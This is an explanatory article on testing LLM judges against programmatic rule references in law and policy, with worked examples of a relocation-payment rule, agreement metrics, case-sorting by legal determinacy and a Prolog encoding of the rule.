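# Testing LLM judges against formal rules in law and policy

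## What it means to test an LLM judge against rules

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another AI system. A developer who wants to know how well a chatbot explains housing law can ask it a thousand questions and have a second model grade the answers. The word "judge" here does not refer to a court, even when the answers are about law. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers also use the grades as rewards in training, and use judges to pick the best of several drafts when a model is in service.

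In law and public policy, some right answers follow from written rules. If a statute determines who gets a payment and nobody disputes the facts, a program can apply the statute and return the verdict. Researchers can then compare the LLM judge's verdicts with the program's, rather than relying only on whether people agree with the judge.

### How judges grade legal answers

In the simplest format, the judge scores a single answer. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), a benchmark on public policy, the judge receives a question, a reference answer with marked key points and the answer to grade, then gives a score from 0 to 5. If a calculation has the wrong result, the answer scores 0 however good the explanation. Other benchmarks supply a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain and how many points each item earns. *Magis-Bench* (2026), built on Brazilian examinations for magistrates, uses the official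 exam rubrics.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one, and many such comparisons produce a ranking. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl discusses the benchmark JudgmentBench, for which practising attorneys graded answers both in pairs and by rubric. The pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while the rubric scores barely recovered it. But pairwise grading doesn't establish that the winning answer follows the rules, because one answer can win even if both get a tenant's entitlement wrong.

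Legal benchmarks use LLM judges because the alternatives are worse. Two sound solutions to a legal problem can differ greatly in wording, as *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, points out, so counting shared words does not work. For legal summaries, Nagl cites correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 between experts' scores and ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but don't test the same thing as essays. Help from GPT-4 raised law students by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve their essays. Human experts can mark open-ended answers, but the expense adds up. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, spent about 221 dollars on having three experts mark 50 instances, a modest sum that recurs for every model and every new version.

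### Reliable is not the same as right

The saving from using an LLM judge is worth little if its grades are wrong, and a judge can pass work that experts fail even when it has the correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public procurement. The written part asks for a judgment on a set of facts, and a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points. GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave them 88, 90 and 85. It gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points available for the use of legal provisions, where the committee had given none. Three scripts are a tiny sample and GPT-4o is a model from 2024, so the size of the gap does not generalize to current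 judges.

An LLM judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict each time it is run on the same item, and valid if its verdicts are correct. Reliability is much easier to measure because researchers don't need to know the correct answers. They can run the judge again on the same items and count how often the verdict changes. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this as part of a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21, so the verdicts it repeated included errors. When shown each pair of answers in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

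Several LLM judges can also agree with one another while their ratings correlate only weakly with those of people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had three LLM judges and three senior law students rate a model's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed with one another far more than the students did about how thorough the analyses were, but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect). The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable without being valid. They may be right, but the students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and ratings in such a narrow range produce low correlations almost regardless of how the judge rates.

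Using people as the standard generally has this problem. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each script, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale that goes up to 18. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, the better judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. A rule that a program can apply settles that question for the cases it covers.

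### A relocation payment

Take an invented rule. A tenant who has to move is entitled to a relocation payment if the tenancy lasted at least twelve months (A) and the landlord ended it (B), unless the tenant's rent arrears exceed two months (C). The arrears do not count if a late benefit payment caused them (D). A, B, C and D are the *conditions*, propositions about the facts on which the outcome depends. With E for entitlement, the rule reads:

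E = A and B and not (C and not D)

Written so that a program can apply it, the rule is a *rule reference*, and what it returns for one set of facts, or *case*, is the *reference verdict*. None of the conditions uses a word like "reasonable", whose application a rule can leave open. Four conditions, each true or false, give sixteen possible cases:

| | C false, D false | C false, D true | C true, D false | C true, D true |
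|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | entitled | entitled | not entitled | entitled |
| A true, B false | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled |
| A false, B true | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled |
| A false, B false | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled | not entitled |

(D can be true while C is false: a late benefit payment may have caused arrears of only one month.)

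Only three of the sixteen cases give entitlement, so a judge that always answers "not entitled" is right in 13 of 16, or 81%. A judge that applies the whole rule except D is right in 15 of 16, or 94%. Its one mistake is on the tenant the legislature wrote the last clause for. These percentages count each combination once, however many tenants it describes. The second judge would do much worse in a town where the benefit office always pays late.

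In real tests, too, giving the same answer every time can match or beat the method being tested. In the human-rights cases of Raina and colleagues, always predicting a violation is right 77% of the time, and the model they examined got the same score under two of three prompts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several methods of checking whether AI agents complied with a policy. The methods' agreement with human labels ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while labelling everything "compliant" would have scored 0.688.

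Losing the last exception is a realistic mistake. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave language models rules with exceptions to exceptions, including an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers ran the seven failures ten times each and got the wrong answer all seventy times, always a refusal to someone who qualified. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from 10% to 1.5%. The researchers work for a company that sells a rule engine as the alternative, and they tested models that answer questions, not models that grade answers. Still, the March result is a clear case of reliability without validity.

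One way to test an LLM judge is to change a single fact and check whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when an edit matters. A judge that never changes its verdict meets the first requirement but fails the second. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. With the judges set to comparable stability, verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed under only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

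The same check can be done by hand for the relocation rule. Its sixteen cases form 32 pairs that differ in one fact, and in eight of those pairs the correct verdict changes. The judge that always refuses changes its verdict in none of the eight. The judge without D changes its verdict in five, or 63%, well below its 94% accuracy on the sixteen cases.

### Putting numbers on agreement

Suppose an assistant tells all sixteen tenants that they will get the payment, and the judge must accept or reject each answer. The reference accepts three of them. A *false alarm* is a rejection where the reference accepts, and a *false pass* is an acceptance where the reference rejects. The table adds a third judge, which omits the arrears clause entirely and so lacks both C and D.

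| Judge | Right | False alarms | False passes | Kappa | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not entitled" | 13 of 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Lacks D | 15 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 83% |
| Lacks C and D | 15 of 16 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 96% |

The last two judges are equally accurate, but one would refuse a tenant who qualifies and the other would pay a tenant who does not. The kind of error also depends on the answers being judged. If the assistant had wrongly told the tenant with the late benefit payment to expect nothing, the judge that lacks D would have accepted that answer, and the same misreading would have counted as a false pass.

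LLM judges used in practice can make far more errors of one kind than the other. *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing AI agents for policy violations, checked its judge against a human consensus on 207 items. The judge flagged 159 items as violations, while the humans flagged 42. It raised false alarms on 121 of the 165 items the humans considered fine and missed 4 of the 42 violations.

*Kappa* corrects agreement for luck. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each label, and divides by the most that could remain:

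kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the judge that always refuses, observed and chance agreement are both 13/16, so kappa is 0. For the judge that lacks D, observed agreement is 0.94 and chance agreement is 0.73, so kappa is 0.76. The correction for chance can be large. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

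Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item has the same label. The law students in the human-rights study agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of the legal analysis was present, but their kappa was 0.14 because the steps were almost always there and most of the agreement was expected by chance. Kappa is safer to read alongside the counts of each type of error than in place of them.

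*AUROC* suits judges that give scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 50%. Its calculation doesn't use a pass mark, so it cannot show whether the pass mark is in the wrong place.

*Rank correlation* compares two orderings, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Researchers use it to rank systems, but it does not measure whether the scores are correct. In the Polish exam, the judge swapped the top two candidates and left the worst in last place, which gives a rank correlation (Spearman's version) of 0.5. Yet it scored every candidate at least 51 points too high and passed all three, who had all failed. High agreement between judges is even weaker evidence that their scores are correct. The four judges of *Magis-Bench* ranked the models almost identically, with a concordance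 of 0.98 out of 1, but Nagl notes that the benchmark compared them only with each other.

### Three senses of anchoring

*Anchoring* here means tying an LLM judge to a rule reference. The reference can be used to test the judge, to give it information, or to correct its scores. Anchoring may work for some of these uses and not others, so evidence that it works for one is not evidence that it works for the rest.

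In a test, the judge grades without seeing the reference, and the researcher then compares its grades with the reference. *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule-based decisions and their justifications, hides its reference annotations and the output of its checking programs from the judge. This kind of test measures the judge's errors without changing the judge.

Informing the judge means putting the rules into its instructions. *Magis-Bench* calls this "anchoring" and gives its judges the official rubric. A judge given the text of the relocation rule no longer needs prior knowledge that D exists, but it still has to apply D correctly, and the Polish judge shows how hard that can be. Results elsewhere are mixed. Nagl reports that on German law exams, a grading scheme and sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders but lowered GPT-5.1's. If the instructions contain the reference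 verdict itself, a later test against that verdict may measure little more than copying.

Correction leaves the judge alone and repairs the statistics. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the true share of good answers. Let p be the share that the judge accepts, s1 the share of good answers that it accepts and s0 the share of bad answers that it rejects. Then:

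true share = (p + s0 − 1) / (s0 + s1 − 1)

The two error rates come from a sample with known labels. People normally provide these labels, but a rule reference could supply them in bulk. The judge that lacks D accepts 2 of the 16 answers, so p is 0.125. Both are among the three good answers, and it rejects all the bad ones. The formula returns 0.125 / 0.667, or 3/16, which is the true share of good answers, but it does not identify which tenant the judge wrongly turned away. For the judge that always refuses, s1 is 0 and s0 is 1, so the denominator is zero and no correction exists.

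*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable as the denominator gets small, and that using the same error rates for several systems assumes the judge errs equally often on each. That assumption can fail under the relocation rule. If every entitled tenant in a new batch qualifies only through the late-benefit clause, the judge that lacks D accepts none of them, and the corrected share is zero no matter how many tenants the reference would accept.

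## Choosing the questions that rules can settle

The table of relocation cases starts from conditions that are already marked true or false, but real tenants describe events, and someone has to decide whether those events make a condition true. A program can calculate the length of a tenancy from two dates. Whether it is true that "the landlord ended it" is obvious for some tenants and arguable for others, although none of the words looks vague. A test of an LLM judge therefore has to start by finding the cases that have a reference verdict.

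### Core and penumbra

The standard account of this difference comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the clear cases the "core of settled meaning" and the unclear ones a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard case and lack others.

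Hart argued that deduction cannot decide the penumbral cases. Once someone has decided that a toy car is a vehicle, it follows that the rule bans it, but the classification itself cannot be deduced. Someone could define a vehicle, to use Hart's example, as something that runs on land, carries a person and propels itself. A program could apply that definition to anything, and it would count an electric toy car as a vehicle but not a bicycle. Whoever wrote the definition made that choice, perhaps without considering the rule's purpose. So a program's ability to return a verdict is no evidence that the case was in the core.

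"The landlord ended it" has a core of clear cases too. A landlord who serves a written notice to leave has ended the tenancy, and a tenant who gives notice to take a job in another city has ended it themselves. But if the landlord threatens to change the locks on Friday and the tenant moves out on Thursday, the phrase can be read two ways. Either the tenant ended the tenancy, because the landlord never served notice, or the landlord ended it, because the tenant left only to avoid a lockout. The rule doesn't settle which reading is correct, so a reference that returns "not entitled" here depends on a choice the legislature did not make.

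Hart believed rules have clear cases as well as uncertain ones, writing that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". The legal scholar Lon Fuller thought Hart had put the lines in the wrong place. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would cover a working army truck that local patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. He also imagined two men arrested under a law against sleeping in railway stations. One was a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. A program that tested only for being asleep would classify the passenger as guilty and the other man as innocent, which is probably the reverse of what the law was meant to do.

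Fuller accepted that some cases are easy, but he claimed they are easy because the answer is the same whatever the rule's exact purpose, not because individual words have a fixed core. Sorting a rule's words into clear and vague ones is therefore not enough for choosing test cases. Someone also has to look at the facts of each case, even when every word seems clear.

### Splitting a question into conditions

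Most legal questions have some parts that a program can decide and some that it can't. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) distinguishes "bound determinations", such as deadlines and eligibility rules, from open-textured analysis, such as deciding what is reasonable. German deadlines, for example, can be calculated without interpretation. A period triggered by an event starts the next day, one month from 31 January ends on the last day of February, and a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to the next working day.

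Heydari and Leowald's example of open-textured analysis is the test for whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce. One of the test's five factors is whether the activity is economic. In their design, the program receives an assessment of each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral, with a written justification, and checks that the analysis covers every factor in the right order. They have proposed this design but not benchmarked it. The same division between assessing the factors and checking that the analysis is complete and in order applies directly to testing LLM judges.

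In the relocation rule, a program can decide A from the dates of the tenancy and C from the rent records. D is mixed. The program can check that a benefit payment was late, but if the tenant also lost a job that month, someone has to decide what caused the arrears. B splits into smaller questions:

- Did the landlord serve notice?
- Did the tenant give notice?
- Did the tenant leave because of a threat, and does that count as the landlord ending the tenancy?

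The first two questions usually settle B. Only the last part of the third question needs interpretation, so the program should take the answer to that part as an input.

A rule can sometimes settle a case even when one of its conditions is in doubt. If B is in doubt, there are eight combinations of A, C and D. In five of them the tenant gets nothing whether or not B holds, because the tenancy was too short or the arrears disqualify them. The verdict depends on B only in the other three. A tenant who left under threat after eight months is a good test case, and a designer who threw out every case with a disputed condition would lose it.

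Later decisions can settle an open condition. Heydari and Leowald describe an account by the philosopher John Horty, in which earlier rulings determine how reasons rank. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its motor makes it dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court is then *required* to treat a motor scooter the same way. It is *forbidden* to treat a child's tricycle as a vehicle, since nothing about the tricycle supports the ban. It is *permitted* to decide either way on an ambulance, because no earlier court has weighed its emergency function.

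Settled legal questions can reopen. Heydari and Leowald mention a dispute over whether a dredge is a "vessel". The appeals court treated an earlier decision as settling that it was not, but in 2005 the US Supreme Court held that it was. A reference verdict therefore needs a date and a jurisdiction, or an LLM judge may lose marks for applying newer law.

Replacing a vague word with a precise one or a number can make more cases testable, but it also changes the rule. Legislators often choose words like "reasonable" or "unconscionable" on purpose, to leave discretion to the courts, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that refining rules made models' judgments more consistent but did not guarantee that those judgments matched what the rulemaker intended.

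### Several defensible decisions: the Reddit study

If the rules support two decisions and the test accepts only one, it will count some correct decisions as errors. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried to measure how often this happens in content moderation at Reddit, where both work. They took more than 193,000 decisions by a model to remove or approve content, none of them used for live enforcement, and had an audit model check each one. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received the content, the site-wide and community rules, the community's precedents and the proposed decision. Its task was to determine whether the decision follows from the rules, which is a different question from whether a human moderator made the same one. It had to cite a rule first and then choose one of three levels:

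- Level 1, robustly defensible: a rule directly and unambiguously authorises the decision.
- Level 2, plausibly defensible: the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support the decision.
- Level 3, indefensible: no rule authorises the decision, the content complies with the cited rule, or the reasoning uses ideas that are not in the rules.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions at level 1 or 2. The Ambiguity Index is the share for which the auditor found that the rules could also support the opposite decision. O'Herlihy and Català compare both with F1, a common measure of agreement with human labels. F1 combines the share of the model's removals that the moderators also made with the share of the moderators' removals that the model also made.

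| | Random sample (26,902) | Sample with extra contested cases (19,899) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 against moderators | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives that are defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

A false negative here is content that the moderators removed and the model approved. The auditor judged that in about four in five of these cases the model's approval did not violate the policy, because either the rules allowed both decisions or the moderators had enforced an unwritten norm. Agreement can also mislead, since in about 6% of decisions the model agreed with the moderators but the auditor found no support in the rules for their shared decision.

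The headline gap of 46.6 points between F1 and the Defensibility Index exaggerates the problem, though. F1 ignores everything that both sides approved, while the index counts every decision. In the sample with extra contested cases, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 decisions, so they agreed on 66%. The index for that sample was 87.3%, which makes the gap 21 points rather than 33. Approvals are also easy to defend when rules only prohibit things, and all the false negatives are approvals. It would help to know the index for a model that approves everything.

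A decision that disagrees with a human moderator's label is still worth checking. In the study's random sample, the auditor found 20.2% of the false negatives indefensible, compared with 7.7% of all decisions.

The most useful experiment in the paper varies how specific the rules are. O'Herlihy and Català took 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community with unusually detailed rules, and audited each one three times, showing the auditor only the rule headings, then the headings with short descriptions, then the full text with exceptions and worked examples. The Ambiguity Index fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then 7.4%, while the Defensibility Index rose only from 97.4% to 98.1%. The change was mostly in removals, which need a rule to authorise them. The auditor put 48.5% of removals at level 1 with headings alone and 74.6% with the full text. Some cases look penumbral only because the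 auditor hasn't seen the whole rule, so a designer should find the full text before declaring a question open.

### Who audits the auditor?

All of these figures come from an auditor that is itself an LLM judge. Its verdicts are not reference verdicts in the sense used here, because no program checks that the decision follows from the rules. Unlike a program, the auditor can also return different verdicts on the same decision. O'Herlihy and Català ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of them chosen because earlier runs had been unstable. In 44 cases, it called the same decision indefensible in somewhere between 10% and 90% of the runs. They attribute the variation mainly to ambiguity in the rules, which may be right, but one run of the auditor still can't settle those cases.

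They anticipate the objection that the indices are circular because they only measure what the auditor prefers, and they offer four replies. One is that an auditor that simply favoured the moderation model would have given it a *low* Defensibility Index. This seems backwards, since an auditor that favours the model would find its decisions defensible, as this one did. The objection matters in practice because the same Gemini model both made and audited the decisions in their calibration on the contested sample.

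The comparison with people is better evidence. Without help from the auditor, 121 respondents rated defensibility on 30 cases, and their ratings correlated with the auditor's levels at 0.66. The correlation is decent, but 30 cases are too few to show where the auditor goes wrong.

The r/AskReddit experiment is the best evidence offered that the auditor doesn't just apply fixed preferences about the decisions, because its answers changed when only the rule text changed. This shows that the auditor responds to the text, but not that it responds correctly, since a model might grow more confident with any longer document. Adding irrelevant text of the same length would help show whether the change came from the content of the rules or from their length.

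Their remaining reply is that the cases the auditor flags as ambiguous also have unstable scores, which are calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. The flags and the scores come from the same model, so they can share its mistakes.

Another problem is that the Ambiguity Index flagged 86% to 90% of the *indefensible* decisions as ambiguous. In these cases the rules support only the opposite decision, so the model is just wrong. In the repeated audits of the random sample, roughly three in ten flagged decisions were indefensible. The study makes a good case that a single human label is too narrow a standard for rule-governed decisions, but there is much weaker support for its 80% figure.

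### Labels that do not follow from the text

A logic solver can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which removes the auditor's discretion. It also exposes how much ordinary legal reading depends on assumptions. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied ContractNLI, a benchmark made from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage P from a contract with a statement S, and the label gives the relation between them. They relabelled part of the benchmark under strict definitions:

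- Entailed: P and not-S cannot both be true.
- Contradicted: P and S cannot both be true.
- Neutral: everything else, including cases where P is relevant but insufficient.

This changed 109 labels, which is 27% of the examples if the total is 400, as in the paper's text, or 22% if it is 500, as in its table. Of these, 71 went from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral.

In one item, a contract lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it, and the statement to be judged is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues label this neutral because the statement follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. In another item, a contract covers all information regardless of the form of disclosure, and the statement is that this may include information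 conveyed verbally. They label this neutral too, because the contract does not say that speech is a form of disclosure. Many lawyers would find the second label absurd. Even these strict labels depend on a judgment about which assumptions are too obvious to need stating. The two annotators agreed on 81% of items, and most of their disagreements were about such assumptions.

The language models made assumptions much more freely. Five models, prompted with the annotation guidelines, labelled between 12% and 30% of all examples as entailed when the strict label was neutral. An LLM judge that did the same would produce false passes against a strict reference while agreeing with many practising lawyers. Whether those passes are errors depends on which assumptions the reference contains, so the designer has to write the assumptions down. Some are hard to notice, such as Wang and colleagues' example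 that contractual duties are normally understood to exclude illegal conduct, even when the contract doesn't say so. They suggest having a solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. They have not tested this, but it would be a sensible use of a lawyer's time.

### Sorting the cases and scoring them

The pieces above suggest a procedure. It starts with the full rule text, including definitions and exceptions, and a fixed date and jurisdiction. For each case:

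1. Mark each condition true, false or open. It is true if the text or a binding decision requires that answer, false if they forbid it, and open if they permit both.
2. For each open condition, list the readings that the text, earlier decisions or official guidance support, with any assumption that each one needs.
3. Run the rule reference once for every combination of readings.
4. Have a person check whether a literal verdict defeats the purpose of the rule, as with Fuller's sleeping passenger. If it does, treat the condition as open.

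If every run returns the same verdict, the case is settled. If the runs differ and the list of readings is complete, several answers are defensible. If nobody can say which readings are acceptable, or a necessary fact is missing, the case is unsettled.

For the relocation rule, suppose that official guidance recognises both readings of a departure under threat, and that no court or guidance has addressed what happens when a bank repossesses the building. None of these tenants is in arrears.

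| Facts | Verdicts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, landlord serves notice | entitled | settled |
| Eight months, tenant leaves after a threat | not entitled on both readings | settled |
| Two years, tenant leaves after a threat | entitled or not entitled | several answers defensible |
| Two years, bank repossesses and tenant leaves | no agreed list of readings | unsettled |

A person should sort the questions, or at least check the sorting. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model asked about a contested legal term can present one reading as fact and leave out competing ones. The sorting should also happen before anyone sees the LLM judge's verdicts. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse an error by deciding that the case was ambiguous.

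Settled cases get ordinary scoring, with one reference verdict and a count of false passes and false alarms.

When several answers are defensible, scoring against a single label can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose two LLM judges each grade one answer in each of 90 cases, of which 70 are settled and 20 have two defensible verdicts. The test's designer labels those 20 according to one reading. The first judge makes five mistakes on the settled cases but happens to share the designer's reading, so it scores 85 out of 90. The second makes no mistakes on the settled cases but uses the other reading, so it scores 70.

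Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem with human raters in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. When people must choose one answer, two raters who both find "yes" and "no" reasonable can appear to disagree. The paper proposes asking raters for a "response set", meaning every answer they consider reasonable, and checking whether the judge's answer is in it. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. When the reference is a rule, the response set comes from running the rule on each reading.

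Set scoring corrects the ranking in the example, giving the first judge 85 and the second 90. But if accepting and rejecting both count as right, the 20 cases can't reveal mistakes and only raise every judge's score. It is better to leave them out of the main accuracy figure and give the judge several answers to each. For the tenant who left after a threat, the judge should accept an answer that grants the payment and explains why the threat counts, and also one that refuses the payment because the landlord never served notice. It should reject an answer that refuses the payment because of arrears, since this tenant has none. The instructions should also specify whether an answer must mention that the point is open.

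Unsettled cases have no reference verdict, and inventing one would only test whether the judge's verdict matches the designer's guess. The program can still check the settled parts of these cases, such as whether the judge flags an answer that gives the wrong length for the tenancy. People have to grade the rest. The number of unsettled cases belongs next to the accuracy figure, because 99% accuracy on settled cases shows much less if those are only a third of the cases tenants bring.

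## Writing the rules as a program that returns verdicts

After sorting the cases, a designer needs a program that decides the settled ones. For the relocation payment, this takes about a dozen lines of code. A tax statute takes far more, and developers now often have a language model write the first draft. An error in the program produces wrong reference verdicts, so the test counts some of an LLM judge's correct verdicts as mistakes.

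### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In 1986, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues published the best-known early attempt, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules rather than sequences of instructions. They pointed out that much statutory law consists of definitions, which convert naturally into rules of the form "a person is a British citizen if ...". The Act was also a fair test because it has the complex syntax, vague terms and references to earlier legislation typical of statutes.

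The program contained no facts about any applicant, so when a rule needed a fact, the software asked the user. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot* calls this technique "query-the-user". It let the user decide whether a vague term applied, and the program then worked out the consequences.

The main criticism came from Philip Leith, who looks back on his published objections in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. He argued that a system built only on the text of the rules treats law as clear rules applied mechanically to facts, and that such rules are a fiction. Judges can manipulate legal sources, which support competing interpretations and have unwritten exceptions.

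This is a serious objection to a program that gives people verdicts on their citizenship. It is weaker against a rule reference, which only has to be right about cases that people have classed as settled. The unwritten exceptions are still a problem, because the people who sorted the cases may not know about them either.

### From statute to tested program

The encoder starts by saving a dated copy of the text and checking it against the official version, since amendment records can be incomplete. If the legislature raises the arrears limit from two months to three on 1 July, the program needs both versions and a way to choose between them, such as the date the tenancy ended. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about legal and company rules, fixes the year of its housing questions at 2021. It also restricts its immigration appeals to 2022–2025 to keep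 the precedents fairly consistent.

Next, the encoder names the conditions and defines each one precisely enough for a stranger to apply. For example, "rent arrears exceed two months" could mean that the tenant owes more than two months' rent, or that the debt is more than two months old. A tenant who missed one payment five months ago and has paid on time since then owes one month's rent. That tenant gets the relocation payment on the first reading but not on the second. If no official source settles the question, the condition is open for that tenant, and the program should run on both readings.

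The version below uses the amount of rent owed. It writes the rule as Prolog clauses, with invented clause numbers for the invented statute:

```prolog
:- dynamic tenancy_months/2, landlord_ended/1,
           months_rent_owed/2, late_benefit_caused_arrears/1.

entitled(T) :-
    tenancy_months(T, M), M >= 12,     % clause 1(a)
    landlord_ended(T),                 % clause 1(b)
    \+ disqualified(T).                % clause 2

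disqualified(T) :-
    months_rent_owed(T, R), R > 2,     % clause 2
    \+ excused(T).                     % clause 3

excused(T) :-
    late_benefit_caused_arrears(T).    % clause 3
```

The symbol `:-` between two parts of a rule means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "Prolog cannot prove what follows". The opening declaration lists the facts that a case file may contain, so Prolog treats an absent fact as unproved instead of stopping with an error.

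Take Ana, who rented for 24 months until the landlord served notice. She owes three months' rent because the benefit office paid late, so both exceptions come into play:

1. Ana's 24 months satisfy clause 1(a), and the landlord's notice satisfies clause 1(b). She is entitled unless Prolog can prove that she is disqualified.
2. She owes more than two months' rent, so she is disqualified unless Prolog can prove that she is excused.
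3. Her file records that the late benefit caused the arrears, so Prolog proves that she is excused.
4. The proof of disqualification therefore fails, and Ana is entitled.

An encoder can also put a whole chain of exceptions into one formula. Simpson and colleagues, who tested models on the spacecraft statute, do this in their company's rule engine. Take a requirement A with an exemption for anyone who meets B. Condition C cancels that exemption, and condition D waives the requirement whatever else is true. The engine turns this into:

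(B and not C) or D or A

The engine evaluates the whole formula every time, so it cannot skip the last exception as a language model might. But a formula no longer follows the order of the statute, so it is harder for a lawyer to check against the text than separate clauses like the ones above.

The comments in the Prolog program link each line to its source. When a judge and the reference disagree, a reviewer can follow these links to the clause in question. In Simpson and colleagues' pipeline, the language model that writes the rules must cite a tag for each one, and a checking step matches the tag to a clause and a direct quotation. If the tag is missing or invalid, the software looks for the most similar passage, which can be a related but wrong clause.

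Solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, can also help to find the clause. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses a language model to encode the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, with a statutory citation for each term. If an agency's explanation for a decision contradicts the rules, the solver extracts a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the citations identify the provisions they came from.

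Then come the test cases. For the relocation rule, four cases are enough to detect the omission of any one clause, and two more check the limits:

| Test case | Correct verdict | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months, landlord ended it, no arrears | not entitled | clause 1(a) missing |
| 24 months, tenant ended it, no arrears | not entitled | clause 1(b) missing |
| 24 months, landlord ended it, owes 3 months' rent | not entitled | clause 2 missing |
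| The same, but a late benefit caused the arrears | entitled | clause 3 missing |
| Exactly 12 months, landlord ended it, no arrears | entitled | "more than 12" instead of "at least 12" |
| 24 months, landlord ended it, owes exactly 2 months' rent | entitled | "at least 2" instead of "more than 2" |

The table of sixteen true-or-false cases could not reveal the last two errors, because it starts after someone has already compared the numbers.

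The correct verdicts should come from a person who has read the statute but not the program. Otherwise the test may only compare the program with itself. Simpson and colleagues report that their engine got all 225 of their benchmark scenarios right, but a script computed the expected answers for 56 of them from the researchers' own formula. One author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote another 58 about construction insurance, and no insurance specialist checked them. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine executes its rules correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that those rules match the law. The researchers acknowledge all of this, guarantee only the execution, and call writing the rules the bottleneck.

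Finally, a second person compares the program with the text, line by line. The reviewers of DeonticBench checked whether the program included every relevant condition, stated the facts faithfully without leaking the answer, ran without errors, and returned the known answer.

### How the main forms handle gaps and conflicts

A rule reference can be written as a Prolog program. It can also be written as an answer set program, which looks similar but can return several consistent sets of conclusions for the same case. Typed relational rules are another option. They are logical formulas that a solver evaluates, and every term in them has a declared kind, such as "person" or "deadline". A designer can also write the rule in a general-purpose programming language such as Python.

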